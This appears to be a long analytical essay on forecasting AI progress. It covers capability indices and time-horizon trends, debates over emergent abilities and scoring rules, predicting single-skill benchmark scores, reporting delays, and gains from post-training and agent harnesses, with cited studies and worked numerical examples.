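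The rate depends little on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues recalculated it 100 times, randomly dropping some benchmarks each time, and the median was 0.54 units per year. To check whether developers were raising scores by training for well-known tests, they also compared benchmarks for which at least one large developer had published a result with benchmarks for which none had. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first kind, which is less than three months' progress at the usual rate, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

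They then tested the trend by fitting a straight line to data from before September 2024 and extending it over the following year. The line slightly underestimated actual progress. They had deliberately chosen a difficult date, because the first reasoning models came out that month and every model that later set a record in their data was a reasoning model. The line came close despite this major change in how developers train models. This is good evidence for regularity, although it is a single test by people who already knew the outcome.

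More recent scores allow a rough check of the same kind. Epoch AI lists record-setting models on its rescaled version of the index, the ECI. Between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose from 136.6 to 150. At that rate it would have reached 162.4 on 9 June 2026, the day Claude Fable 5 came out, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. The match is this close partly by luck, since a line that starts from o1, three months after o1-mini, gives 159.6. But both predictions fall within Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 (159.3 to 165.8). Epoch AI recalculates all the scores whenever new results arrive, so a forecaster in August 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.

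### Two mistakes in reading a trend

Todd attributes his underestimates of progress partly to the mistake of averaging the older, slower trend with the faster recent one. He did so because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last.

Epoch AI puts progress on its index since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. In August 2025, when the record was 150, a forecaster who averaged the two rates would have expected about 158 by the following June. The actual record was 4 points higher. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 4-point error means a time horizon almost twice as long as expected.

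A forecaster who can't decide between two trends would do better to publish an interval that includes both, or to give each a probability, than to average them, because neither trend predicts the midpoint. Extending a single fitted line can repeat this mistake. When Ho and colleagues allowed their trend to bend once, they got 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. If that bend is real, anyone who extends the overall rate of 0.55 is averaging an old trend with a new one.

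Todd's other mistake was to read benchmark scores as if they rose in straight lines. Suppose the best score on a new test goes from 2% to 4%. The odds of a correct answer have gone from 2:98 to 4:96, so they have slightly more than doubled. If the odds keep growing by the same factor, the log-odds rise by an equal amount each period. Someone who expects equal gains in percentage points will soon be far too low:

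| Periods after the first score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains in log-odds | 2% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 26% | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Equal gains in percentage points | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% |

Todd's statement that a rise from 2% to 4% is the same "size" as one from 10% to 20% is approximate. In log-odds, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 18.5%.

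The curve also flattens near the top. In the next period it reaches 86%, whereas extending the jump from 42% to 60% in a straight line gives 96%. Straight-line forecasts are therefore too low on new tests and too high on nearly saturated ones. AI Digest's respondents made both errors, forecasting too low on Cybench and too high on SWE-bench Verified, though they had other reasons as well.

A forecaster who knows the shape of the curve also needs to know the rate. Suppose the test has 100 questions and the second model answers four correctly, as in the table. The prediction for the last period is then 75%. If the model had answered three correctly, the same method would have predicted 27%, and if it had answered five, 94%. A difference of one answer, which could be luck, lowers the forecast by 48 points or raises it by 19. Forecasters are therefore not entirely to blame for their misses on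 new, hard benchmarks. Steinhardt's contestants, for instance, had to predict scores on MATH five months after its release.

An index reduces this problem by estimating the rate from many tests at once. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, but too few of those later forecasts have reached their target dates to show how much the corrections helped.

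### Whether the scale has equal steps

Calling progress "steady" assumes that a step at the bottom of the scale is as large as a step at the top. There is no way to check this for capability as we can for length with a ruler. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test and describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. But IQ has the same problem. The steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are both 15 points because of how psychologists constructed the scale, and it is hard to say what it would mean for them to be equal amounts of intelligence.

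Under the index's S-shaped curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88% on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues also tried a rule in which scores rise in a straight line with capability until they reach 0% or 100%. This rule fitted the data about equally well, but it makes the first rise about one and a half times as large as the second. The benchmark scores don't show which rule gives the true size of these gains, or whether there is a true size.

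The choice of scale can change how progress looks. Measured in hours, METR's 50% time horizon grew more in the ten weeks between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 than in all the years before. On Epoch AI's index, the two models score 150 and 155, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The two measures agree much better if we take the logarithm of the time horizon, but the data don't show whether hours or their logarithm is closer to "real" capability.

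The tests also change, because people who write benchmarks want to distinguish the best current models from each other. Many recent tests involve mathematics, programming and long chains of reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards such subjects, so some of the apparent acceleration since 2024 could come from the choice of tests.

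Another index shows how much composition may affect the scores. Vellum, a software company, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, well behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. But Artificial Analysis (2026), which produces the index, gives the two models the same score in a September assessment. The most likely reason is that the index was revised. If so, a forecast that Fable would stay ahead could have failed without any change in either model.

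The best reply is that a forecast doesn't need each point on the index to represent an equal gain in capability. If we squared every index value, the graph would bend, but each new value would correspond to the same benchmark results as the old one. The trend line, redrawn on the new scale, would predict the same results on the same dates. The choice of scale still matters because people tend to extend whichever line looks straight, but they can test that choice on later models, as Ho and colleagues did. Curves that fit several years of data equally well usually stay close together for another year, even if they diverge over ten.

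I find this reply convincing for short-range forecasts, such as a prediction that next June's best model will score about 80% on a particular test. That prediction is clear enough to check against the result. But the reply doesn't support every claim people make from the graphs. A statement that AI improved twice as much this year as last has no clear meaning until somebody justifies the scale.

### One capability or many

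Using a single index also means assuming that there is one main thing to measure. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this assumption with data from a July 2026 leaderboard. The data included four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid work, and eight tests of subjects such as academic knowledge and scientific programming. Ninety-six configurations, each a model at a particular effort setting, had complete results.

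Zhu used factor analysis, which looks for hidden quantities that make several scores rise and fall together. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and newer models tended to score higher on it. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance. These results support using one number for overall capability.

In a second test, Zhu hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the differences between configurations, and a version with three factors explained 81%. That small advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. One number therefore captures most of the information in the benchmarks, though it probably misses some.

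The 77% figure probably overstates the index's predictive power. Zhu still had the other three economic benchmarks available when predicting the fourth. The sample also mixed strong and weak models, which are easy to tell apart, whereas a buyer usually chooses among strong models released within a few months of each other. A forecaster has no scores for a model that doesn't exist yet. Release timing and model scale alone explained only 46% of the differences in economic scores, although that figure may understate how well they predict the best model's scores, since many of the newer models in such a sample are small and cheap.

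### From an index to a named test

Epoch AI fits a curve for each benchmark that gives a model's expected score at any index value. A forecaster can extend the index to next June and read the expected score off the curve, though each step adds uncertainty.

On an invented benchmark, a model with an index value of 155 scores 50%, and every 5 additional index points multiply the odds of success by e, about 2.7. Fable 5's central value of 162.5 implies a score of 82%, and the ends of its 90% interval imply about 70% and 90%. That range of about 20 percentage points is for a model that already exists, and it doesn't include uncertainty about the trend or the benchmark's own curve.

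Converting capability into time horizons magnifies the uncertainty further. Ho and colleagues convert capability, C, into a time horizon with the formula e^(3.69C − 4.58). Over eighteen months, their central rate of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by 21, while the low and high ends of the rate's confidence interval multiply the horizon by 12 and 41. A one-hour horizon could grow to anywhere from 12 to 41 hours, even if the conversion formula is exactly right and the trend doesn't change.

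The curves are least reliable for new and difficult benchmarks. When almost every model scores near zero, the results give little information about how much more capability a good score would require. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests. A forecaster who predicts the index exactly may therefore still predict too low a score on the newest tests, and will find out only when models start to pass them.

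## The view that totals can be forecast but single skills cannot

Some researchers accept that overall progress is regular but doubt that this helps much in forecasting any particular skill. They think a forecaster can know roughly how good next year's best model will be and still not know whether it can do a specific job that an employer or a regulator cares about. The idea became prominent in 2022, when some abilities seemed to appear without warning as language models grew, even though loss was already falling smoothly.

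### Smooth totals and sudden skills

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, called it paradoxical that totals can be forecast but single skills cannot. Their clearest example was GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 in several sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. Anyone who had tested only the versions below 6 billion parameters would have had little reason to expect the 80% result.

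Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, because seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. If the scores on 38 benchmarks each stray from their trends by about 10 points, independently of one another, their average strays by only 10/√38, or about 1.6 points. Real deviations are not fully independent, but the average still varies less than the individual scores. Averaging also hides large changes, since a 40-point jump in one of the 38 scores raises the average by only about one point.

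Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of similar cases, which they called emergent abilities. One is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the model's design or training objective, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. So even GPT-3's developers could not tell whether it had failed because of its design or because it was too small.

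Wei and colleagues also warned that the model size at which a skill appears isn't fixed, because better training data can lower it. A forecaster who learns that a skill needs 100 billion parameters this year can't rely on that number next year.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. The chances for the separate tokens multiply, so if each token is right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, all ten tokens of an answer are right with probability p^10:

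| Chance that each token is right | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Average number of wrong tokens | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

When p rises from 50% to 70%, the model makes two fewer mistakes per answer, but the share of answers it gets entirely right rises only from 0.1% to 2.8%. When p rises from 90% to 99%, it makes about one fewer mistake per answer, and that share rises by 55 percentage points. A graph of entirely correct answers therefore shows a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, while a graph of wrong tokens shows steady improvement.

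Schaeffer and his co-authors tested this on GPT-3 models by having them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When each answer was marked right or wrong, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger, but the same answers showed gradual improvement when the researchers counted the corrections each one needed. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models were sometimes right, more often than chance would explain.

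A small test will usually miss a rare success. A model that solves 0.1% of problems will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten. An evaluator would need 10,000 questions to see about ten successes. Small models probably had some of the skills they seemed to lack, but succeeded too rarely for the tests to detect them.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, in which other researchers had marked apparent cases of emergence. More than 92% of the cases came from two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the output matches the correct text exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option highest. Schaeffer and his co-authors also produced apparent sudden abilities in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

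The formula is a simplification because mistakes are not independent. In a long sum, one carrying error can make several digits wrong. Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the criticism. They found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answer was already improving in models that still scored close to chance. But they thought scoring without partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where no answer is partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that choosing the top option is also all-or-nothing. When they took account of how much probability Google's LaMDA models gave the correct option, the jumps on those tasks disappeared too.

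Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work didn't fully dispel the notion of emergence. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts the criticism of accuracy scores but still finds discontinuous behaviour using continuous measurements of what happens inside small models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends calling an ability emergent only if the jump persists when researchers change the scoring rule or the prompt and when they separate easy questions from hard ones. Ideally, they should also find a change in how the model does the task.

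### Why users still see jumps

A smoother score shows that a model is improving, but users usually need the whole answer to be correct. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and a program with one wrong line may not run. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the model must convert the smooth measure back into a success rate, which magnifies small errors in that measure.

In the ten-token example, a forecaster who predicts 95% accuracy per token when the truth is 90% will expect a success rate of 60%, when the actual rate is 35%. Small forecasting errors matter more for longer answers. At 100 tokens, a rise in accuracy per token from 98% to 99% nearly triples the success rate, so a forecaster would have to know the error rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

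The scoring-rule argument makes the jumps less mysterious and helps identify where early signs might appear, but outsiders can't use it to predict when a jump will happen. Even OpenAI, which predicted GPT-4's pass rates from much smaller models, left the hardest problems out of its predictions.

### Wrong answers and different data

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a different obstacle to forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests, even though these tests look easier to forecast because the model only has to pick one of a few options. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, they studied five families of openly available models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, on twelve such benchmarks.

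A language model spreads its probability over every possible continuation of a text, including many that are not among the options listed in a multiple-choice question. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the most likely wrong option 0.8%, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives the correct option 3% and the wrong one 4%, so it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the correct option three times the probability that the small model did. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one.

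Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and their co-authors measured how closely results on each question in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, followed training computation within a model family. When they used the log-probability of the correct answer, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. That share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer with the other options, and it fell further when they marked answers right or wrong. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

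Brier scores, which reflect how much probability the model gives each option, did not solve the problem. They had made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, so removing a jump from a graph isn't enough to make the next point predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that researchers may be able to find scaling laws for the wrong options too, which would help with tests of this kind.

Scores on single skills also depend on the mix of training data, which makes them harder to forecast from computation alone. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design and data sources, changing only the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other material. With equal computation, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and on BBH, a set of varied reasoning problems. A formula that uses only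 computation would have predicted the same score for both. Models with similar loss on ordinary text also got different scores. Ge and colleagues made better predictions by giving more weight to the tokens that matter for a given skill, but they had to work out the weights from the scores of existing models.

Most scaling laws fitted to a single task don't extrapolate reliably, according to a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). In Patel and colleagues' own example, a curve relating loss to HellaSwag scores fitted the early part of a training run well, with an R² above 0.9, but was 9 points too high by the end. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a good fit to past results whether the curve will continue to hold.

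### What newer methods can predict

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high a score developers can reach after post-training, given the amount of computation used in pre-training. This is easier than predicting the score of one model. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually the following three months.

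On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test doesn't measure how close the curve was to the scores. A line drawn at a perfect score would also pass, because no model can exceed it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also used a measure that penalizes curves for being far from the scores. Across all six benchmarks, the curve's penalty was about a fifth lower than that of a flat line that ignored computation.

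The curves were tested only at levels of computation that appeared in both periods. The method can therefore be used to estimate how well next quarter's models of a familiar size are likely to do, but this test doesn't show whether it works for a model larger than any before it. It failed mainly on hard competition mathematics, where new models kept exceeding the old limit. The estimated best attainable score there for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in the data. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, the estimate rose from 15% to 52%.

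Their data also support the broader claim that totals are easier to forecast than single skills. Three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores across the benchmarks, but only one clearly rose with computation.

Patel and colleagues looked for earlier signs of progress by measuring how well each model predicted every next token in a solution written by an expert. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognize the crucial steps in a solution. The experts in their experiments were stronger AI models, though the method also works with solutions written by people. They derived 80 measurements from the models' predictions and looked for combinations that matched benchmark results.

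Their best combination ranked 18 models on reasoning tests that had not been used to choose it. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 means a perfect match, compared with 0.36 for loss on general text. In another experiment, they used tiny models to compare 25 possible training datasets for a billion-parameter model. More than 85% of the time, they correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better model, using about 1/100,000 of the larger model's training computation.

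They also forecast how one 7-billion-parameter model would score after 1.4 million training steps, using only the first 80,000. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten. On OpenBookQA, a science test, it was wrong by 7 points, while the forecast from computation was almost exact. All ten were multiple-choice tests that don't need long reasoning, and they did not try the method on agents. The method also requires a good solution to learn from, which may not exist for the problems people most want AI to solve.

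In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's score on a test can be predicted from a written description of the test. They collected 2,290 descriptions of tests from research papers, removed the tests' names, and asked other language models to predict how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. GPT-5 was the most accurate, with an average error of about 15 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 21 to 23 points for guessing the average score every time. In a small trial with 140 predictions, seven doctoral students did only slightly better than guessing the average.

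GPT-5 was better at predicting which of two versions of a test would be harder. It did about as well on 79 newly published results as on older ones, so it wasn't relying only on memorized scores. With web search, its average error on the new results was 14 points, and 9 points on the 23 for which it was more than 50% confident. Park and colleagues examined the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores and found that in about a third, GPT-5 had underestimated how mistakes accumulate over several steps, as in the ten-token example.

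All these predictions were about models that already existed. They could help a researcher decide whether a new test would be too easy or too hard to be worth building, but they don't show what next year's model will be able to do.

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task, may give an earlier warning. Snell and colleagues proposed in 2024 that if a small model can learn a task with a little extra training, a larger one may soon manage it without. A case collected by Wei and colleagues shows why this could work. Training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones, so the benefit looked emergent. Soon afterwards, another group achieved it with smaller models of a different design, which showed that small size had not ruled it out.

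### What the developer chooses to train

Most of this research assumes that developers will keep training models in much the same way. Reinforcement learning makes that less likely, because a developer can pick a subject with checkable tasks and train the model heavily on it. The model may then improve quickly in that subject while its other skills hardly change.

Two companies could start with equally good base models, and one could train its model to work with spreadsheets while the other trains its model to design computer chips. A scaling law for the base models would give the same forecast for both, but a year later they might have very different strengths. To predict this, an outsider would have to predict a business decision, and companies usually keep such plans confidential.

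The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared base models with the best post-trained models of similar computation. On MMLU-Pro, the base models were already close to the limit. In mathematics and instruction following, they were far below it, so post-training made much more difference there. The study doesn't separate reinforcement learning from other kinds of post-training, so it doesn't show how much of the gap each explains. But mathematics was also where the old limits failed most clearly.

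This kind of surprise differs from the ones that researchers discussed in 2022, such as GPT-3's ability to add, which nobody had set out to teach it and which its developers discovered by testing. When a company uses reinforcement learning to improve a skill, the result may surprise everyone except the people who planned it. Even they don't know in advance how much the model will improve or how much the training will help with other tasks. Outsiders can narrow the possibilities by asking which tasks a computer can check and which skills customers will pay for. They could have identified programming this way, but not when models would improve at it or how well they would score.

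### What can be answered before training

A developer that keeps its methods fixed can use small models to predict a much larger model's loss and its success on problems that the small models sometimes solve, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It can also use small models to choose between training datasets. Outsiders can estimate how well open models of a familiar size will do on a knowledge test over the next few months, if they know how much computation went into them. They can also roughly guess how hard a new test will be for a current model.

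No forecasting method has yet proved reliable for tasks on which every existing model scores zero. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They called these tasks prime candidates for emergence but could not say how large a model each would need. Measures that give partial credit might have helped with some. It is even harder to predict performance on long tasks, where small errors accumulate, or skills that depend on a developer's unpublished training plans.

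Forecasters also have to think of a skill before they can predict it. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for role-playing. Players found that they could get the game to discuss any subject with the right inputs, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. An accurate forecast of how well the model would play a fantasy character could still have missed those other abilities.

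## The view that systems change faster than forecasts can follow

A forecaster who picks the right skill and a sound method may still be working from old measurements. AI systems keep improving between the day someone tests them and the day a forecast based on those tests is read. Some people who follow AI closely think this delay is a large part of why forecasting is hard, and that it matters more as progress speeds up. Developers can also improve or otherwise change a system without releasing anything that outsiders would recognize as new.

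### From the training run to the reader

*We need Git for AI Timelines*, a forum post, argues that the AI Futures Project's quarterly forecast updates can't keep pace with AI progress, using the spring of 2026 as its example. In the update published in early April, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median date for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over an AI company's programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Five days later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR published a time horizon for it on 8 May. Anyone who relied on the quarterly updates alone might have waited until July to learn how the model affected the forecast.

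Some of the delay comes before a model is public, because developers first test it and often use it internally. Outside testing adds more delay and can stall. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already describes the task suite METR had enlarged in January as "nearly saturated", so METR had to design longer tasks before it could properly measure stronger models.

Analysts need several results before they can tell whether a trend has changed. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The estimate was so uncertain that Lee couldn't say whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

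Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gain that had previously taken about six months and this time took two. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's estimate of the new rate depends on when the trend is assumed to have changed. If it changed with Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changed with Opus 4.6, growth rose to 67.4 points a year, but that figure rests almost entirely on one model.

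Reports for governments take the longest. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, first came out in January 2025 and was meant to be annual. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by the report's chair, Bengio, and two lead writers, Clare and Prunkl, explains why they published an early update that year. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. The longest 50% time horizon had grown from about 40 minutes in January to more than two hours in August, so a minister relying on the original report that summer would have underestimated it by a factor of three.

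### What a delay costs

If the time horizon doubles every T months, data that are d months old understate today's horizon by a factor of 2^(d/T). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts T at seven months for the whole period since 2019, while Kinniment and colleagues give a recent figure of 3.6 months. The choice between them makes a large difference:

| Age of the data | Understatement if T = 7 months | Understatement if T = 3.6 months |
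|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

The results in a report can realistically be six months old by the time people read them, even if they were new when the writing began. This happens if the report takes three months to write and people read it, on average, three months after it comes out.

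The formula treats progress as smooth, but progress arrives in releases, so a short delay can sometimes cause a much larger error than the table shows. For example, the median expert in LEAP's survey expected METR's 80% time horizon to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to the long-run trend. But Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 13 days before the survey opened, and METR later put its horizon at 3.1 hours. With that starting value and the same growth rate, the forecast would have been about seven hours. A delay of a few weeks in measuring one model therefore halved the forecast, whereas the error expected from the table is 10 or 20%.

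Measurement errors can be as large as the gains from a few months of progress. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks raises the time horizons by 28 to 47%. If horizons double every 3.6 months, that equals one to two months of progress, and the possible systematic error of a factor of 2.3 equals more than four months. Better measurements may therefore be as useful as newer ones for estimating the current horizon.

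### Gains without a new base model

Researchers have tried to measure how much a system can gain without a new base model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews techniques that improve a model after its first large training run. Some teach a model to use a search engine or a calculator. Others change the prompt, organize several copies of the model into an agent, or generate many answers and choose the best.

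These techniques improve different skills, so Davidson and colleagues defined a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times as much training computation a model would need to perform as well without the technique as it does with it. If a model with a calculator does as well as a model trained with five times the computation and no calculator, the gain is 5.

Toolformer, for example, was a model with 6.7 billion parameters whose developers taught it to use tools, including a calculator, a calendar and a search engine. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing training computation more than 20-fold. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

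Most of the techniques in the review had a gain of more than 5, and some exceeded 20, usually for less than 1% of the original training computation. But they often increased the computation needed to run the model. Asking a model to reason step by step gave a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks but took about ten times as much computation per answer. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and submitting the one that a second model rated highest gave a gain of more than 26 and took about 200 times as much.

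The gains were also uneven. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained on human preferences, showed a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language tests. A gain of 20 on one test is therefore worth much less than a 20-fold increase in training, which usually improves almost everything. Davidson and colleagues also took their data from other people's papers, had little confidence in any single estimate, and could not say how much the techniques would achieve together.

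Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training computation to benchmark scores for OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to estimate how much training computation GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the computation, so someone who forecast o1's scores from training computation alone would have expected only a small improvement.

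Similar comparisons between Claude models gave gains from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. About half the gain came from the training and half from letting the model write out more reasoning before it answered. Epoch AI says these figures are rough, since outsiders have to guess which older model each reasoning model was developed from. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed almost no improvement.

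OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A forecaster who ranked models by training computation would have wrongly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues likewise say that the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs.

A fixed multiplier for each technique wouldn't solve the problem. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) lets the gain vary with the amount of computation. Suppose a technique gives a gain of 2x in small models and 10x in large ones. As companies train larger models, the measured gain will rise from 2x to 10x, and researchers will seem to be finding better methods even though they are only using the same one at a larger scale.

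### How much the scaffold matters

Developers can also improve a system without changing the model, by improving the software around it, called the scaffold. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores for the same model on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard differ by up to 19.4 points depending on the scaffold. Scores for different Claude models with the same scaffold differ by 22.8 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from a smaller version of the test, on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another.

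Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, compared scaffolds on the same tasks with the same models and found that pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points, while the cost per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models with three scaffolds on 642 tasks and found that the choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in success and the scaffold for 0.3%. Because variance is measured in squared units, a typical difference between scaffolds was about a third, not a ninth, of a typical difference between models.

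How much a scaffold matters seems to depend on the model and the task. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% on software repairs, depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2% and 77.6%. Hu and colleagues tested ten openly available models with a simple scaffold and an elaborate one. The elaborate scaffold mostly helped weaker models on routine repairs, but it helped stronger models more on open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, because weaker models couldn't make good use of it. Scaffolds are therefore likely to become less of a problem for forecasts about familiar tasks, but they may still cause surprises on the long projects that employers care about.

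### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

The widest recent gap comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI has to learn to play without instructions. People can solve all of them. On the day GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which gives the model's scores as 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness.

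The harnesses differ mainly in what the model retains. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. This difference affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

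OpenAI had noticed the effect in July with an older model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% after the company switched on the same two features, with no change to the model itself. Until then, the harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out each game from scratch on every turn. The harness had also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products already kept this information, so customers had been using a more capable system than the earlier score implied.

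Both of Astra's scores are useful. ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies because every model plays under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter comes closer to measuring capability. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a very large increase, but a forecaster who drew a trend through the mismatched scores would have overstated it by 37 points. A question asked in August about the best ARC-AGI-3 score by the end of September would have had a single answer only if it specified the harness.

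### Change under an unchanged name

A product can also change while its name stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Many users had been complaining that GPT-4 was getting worse, and some took the paper as proof.

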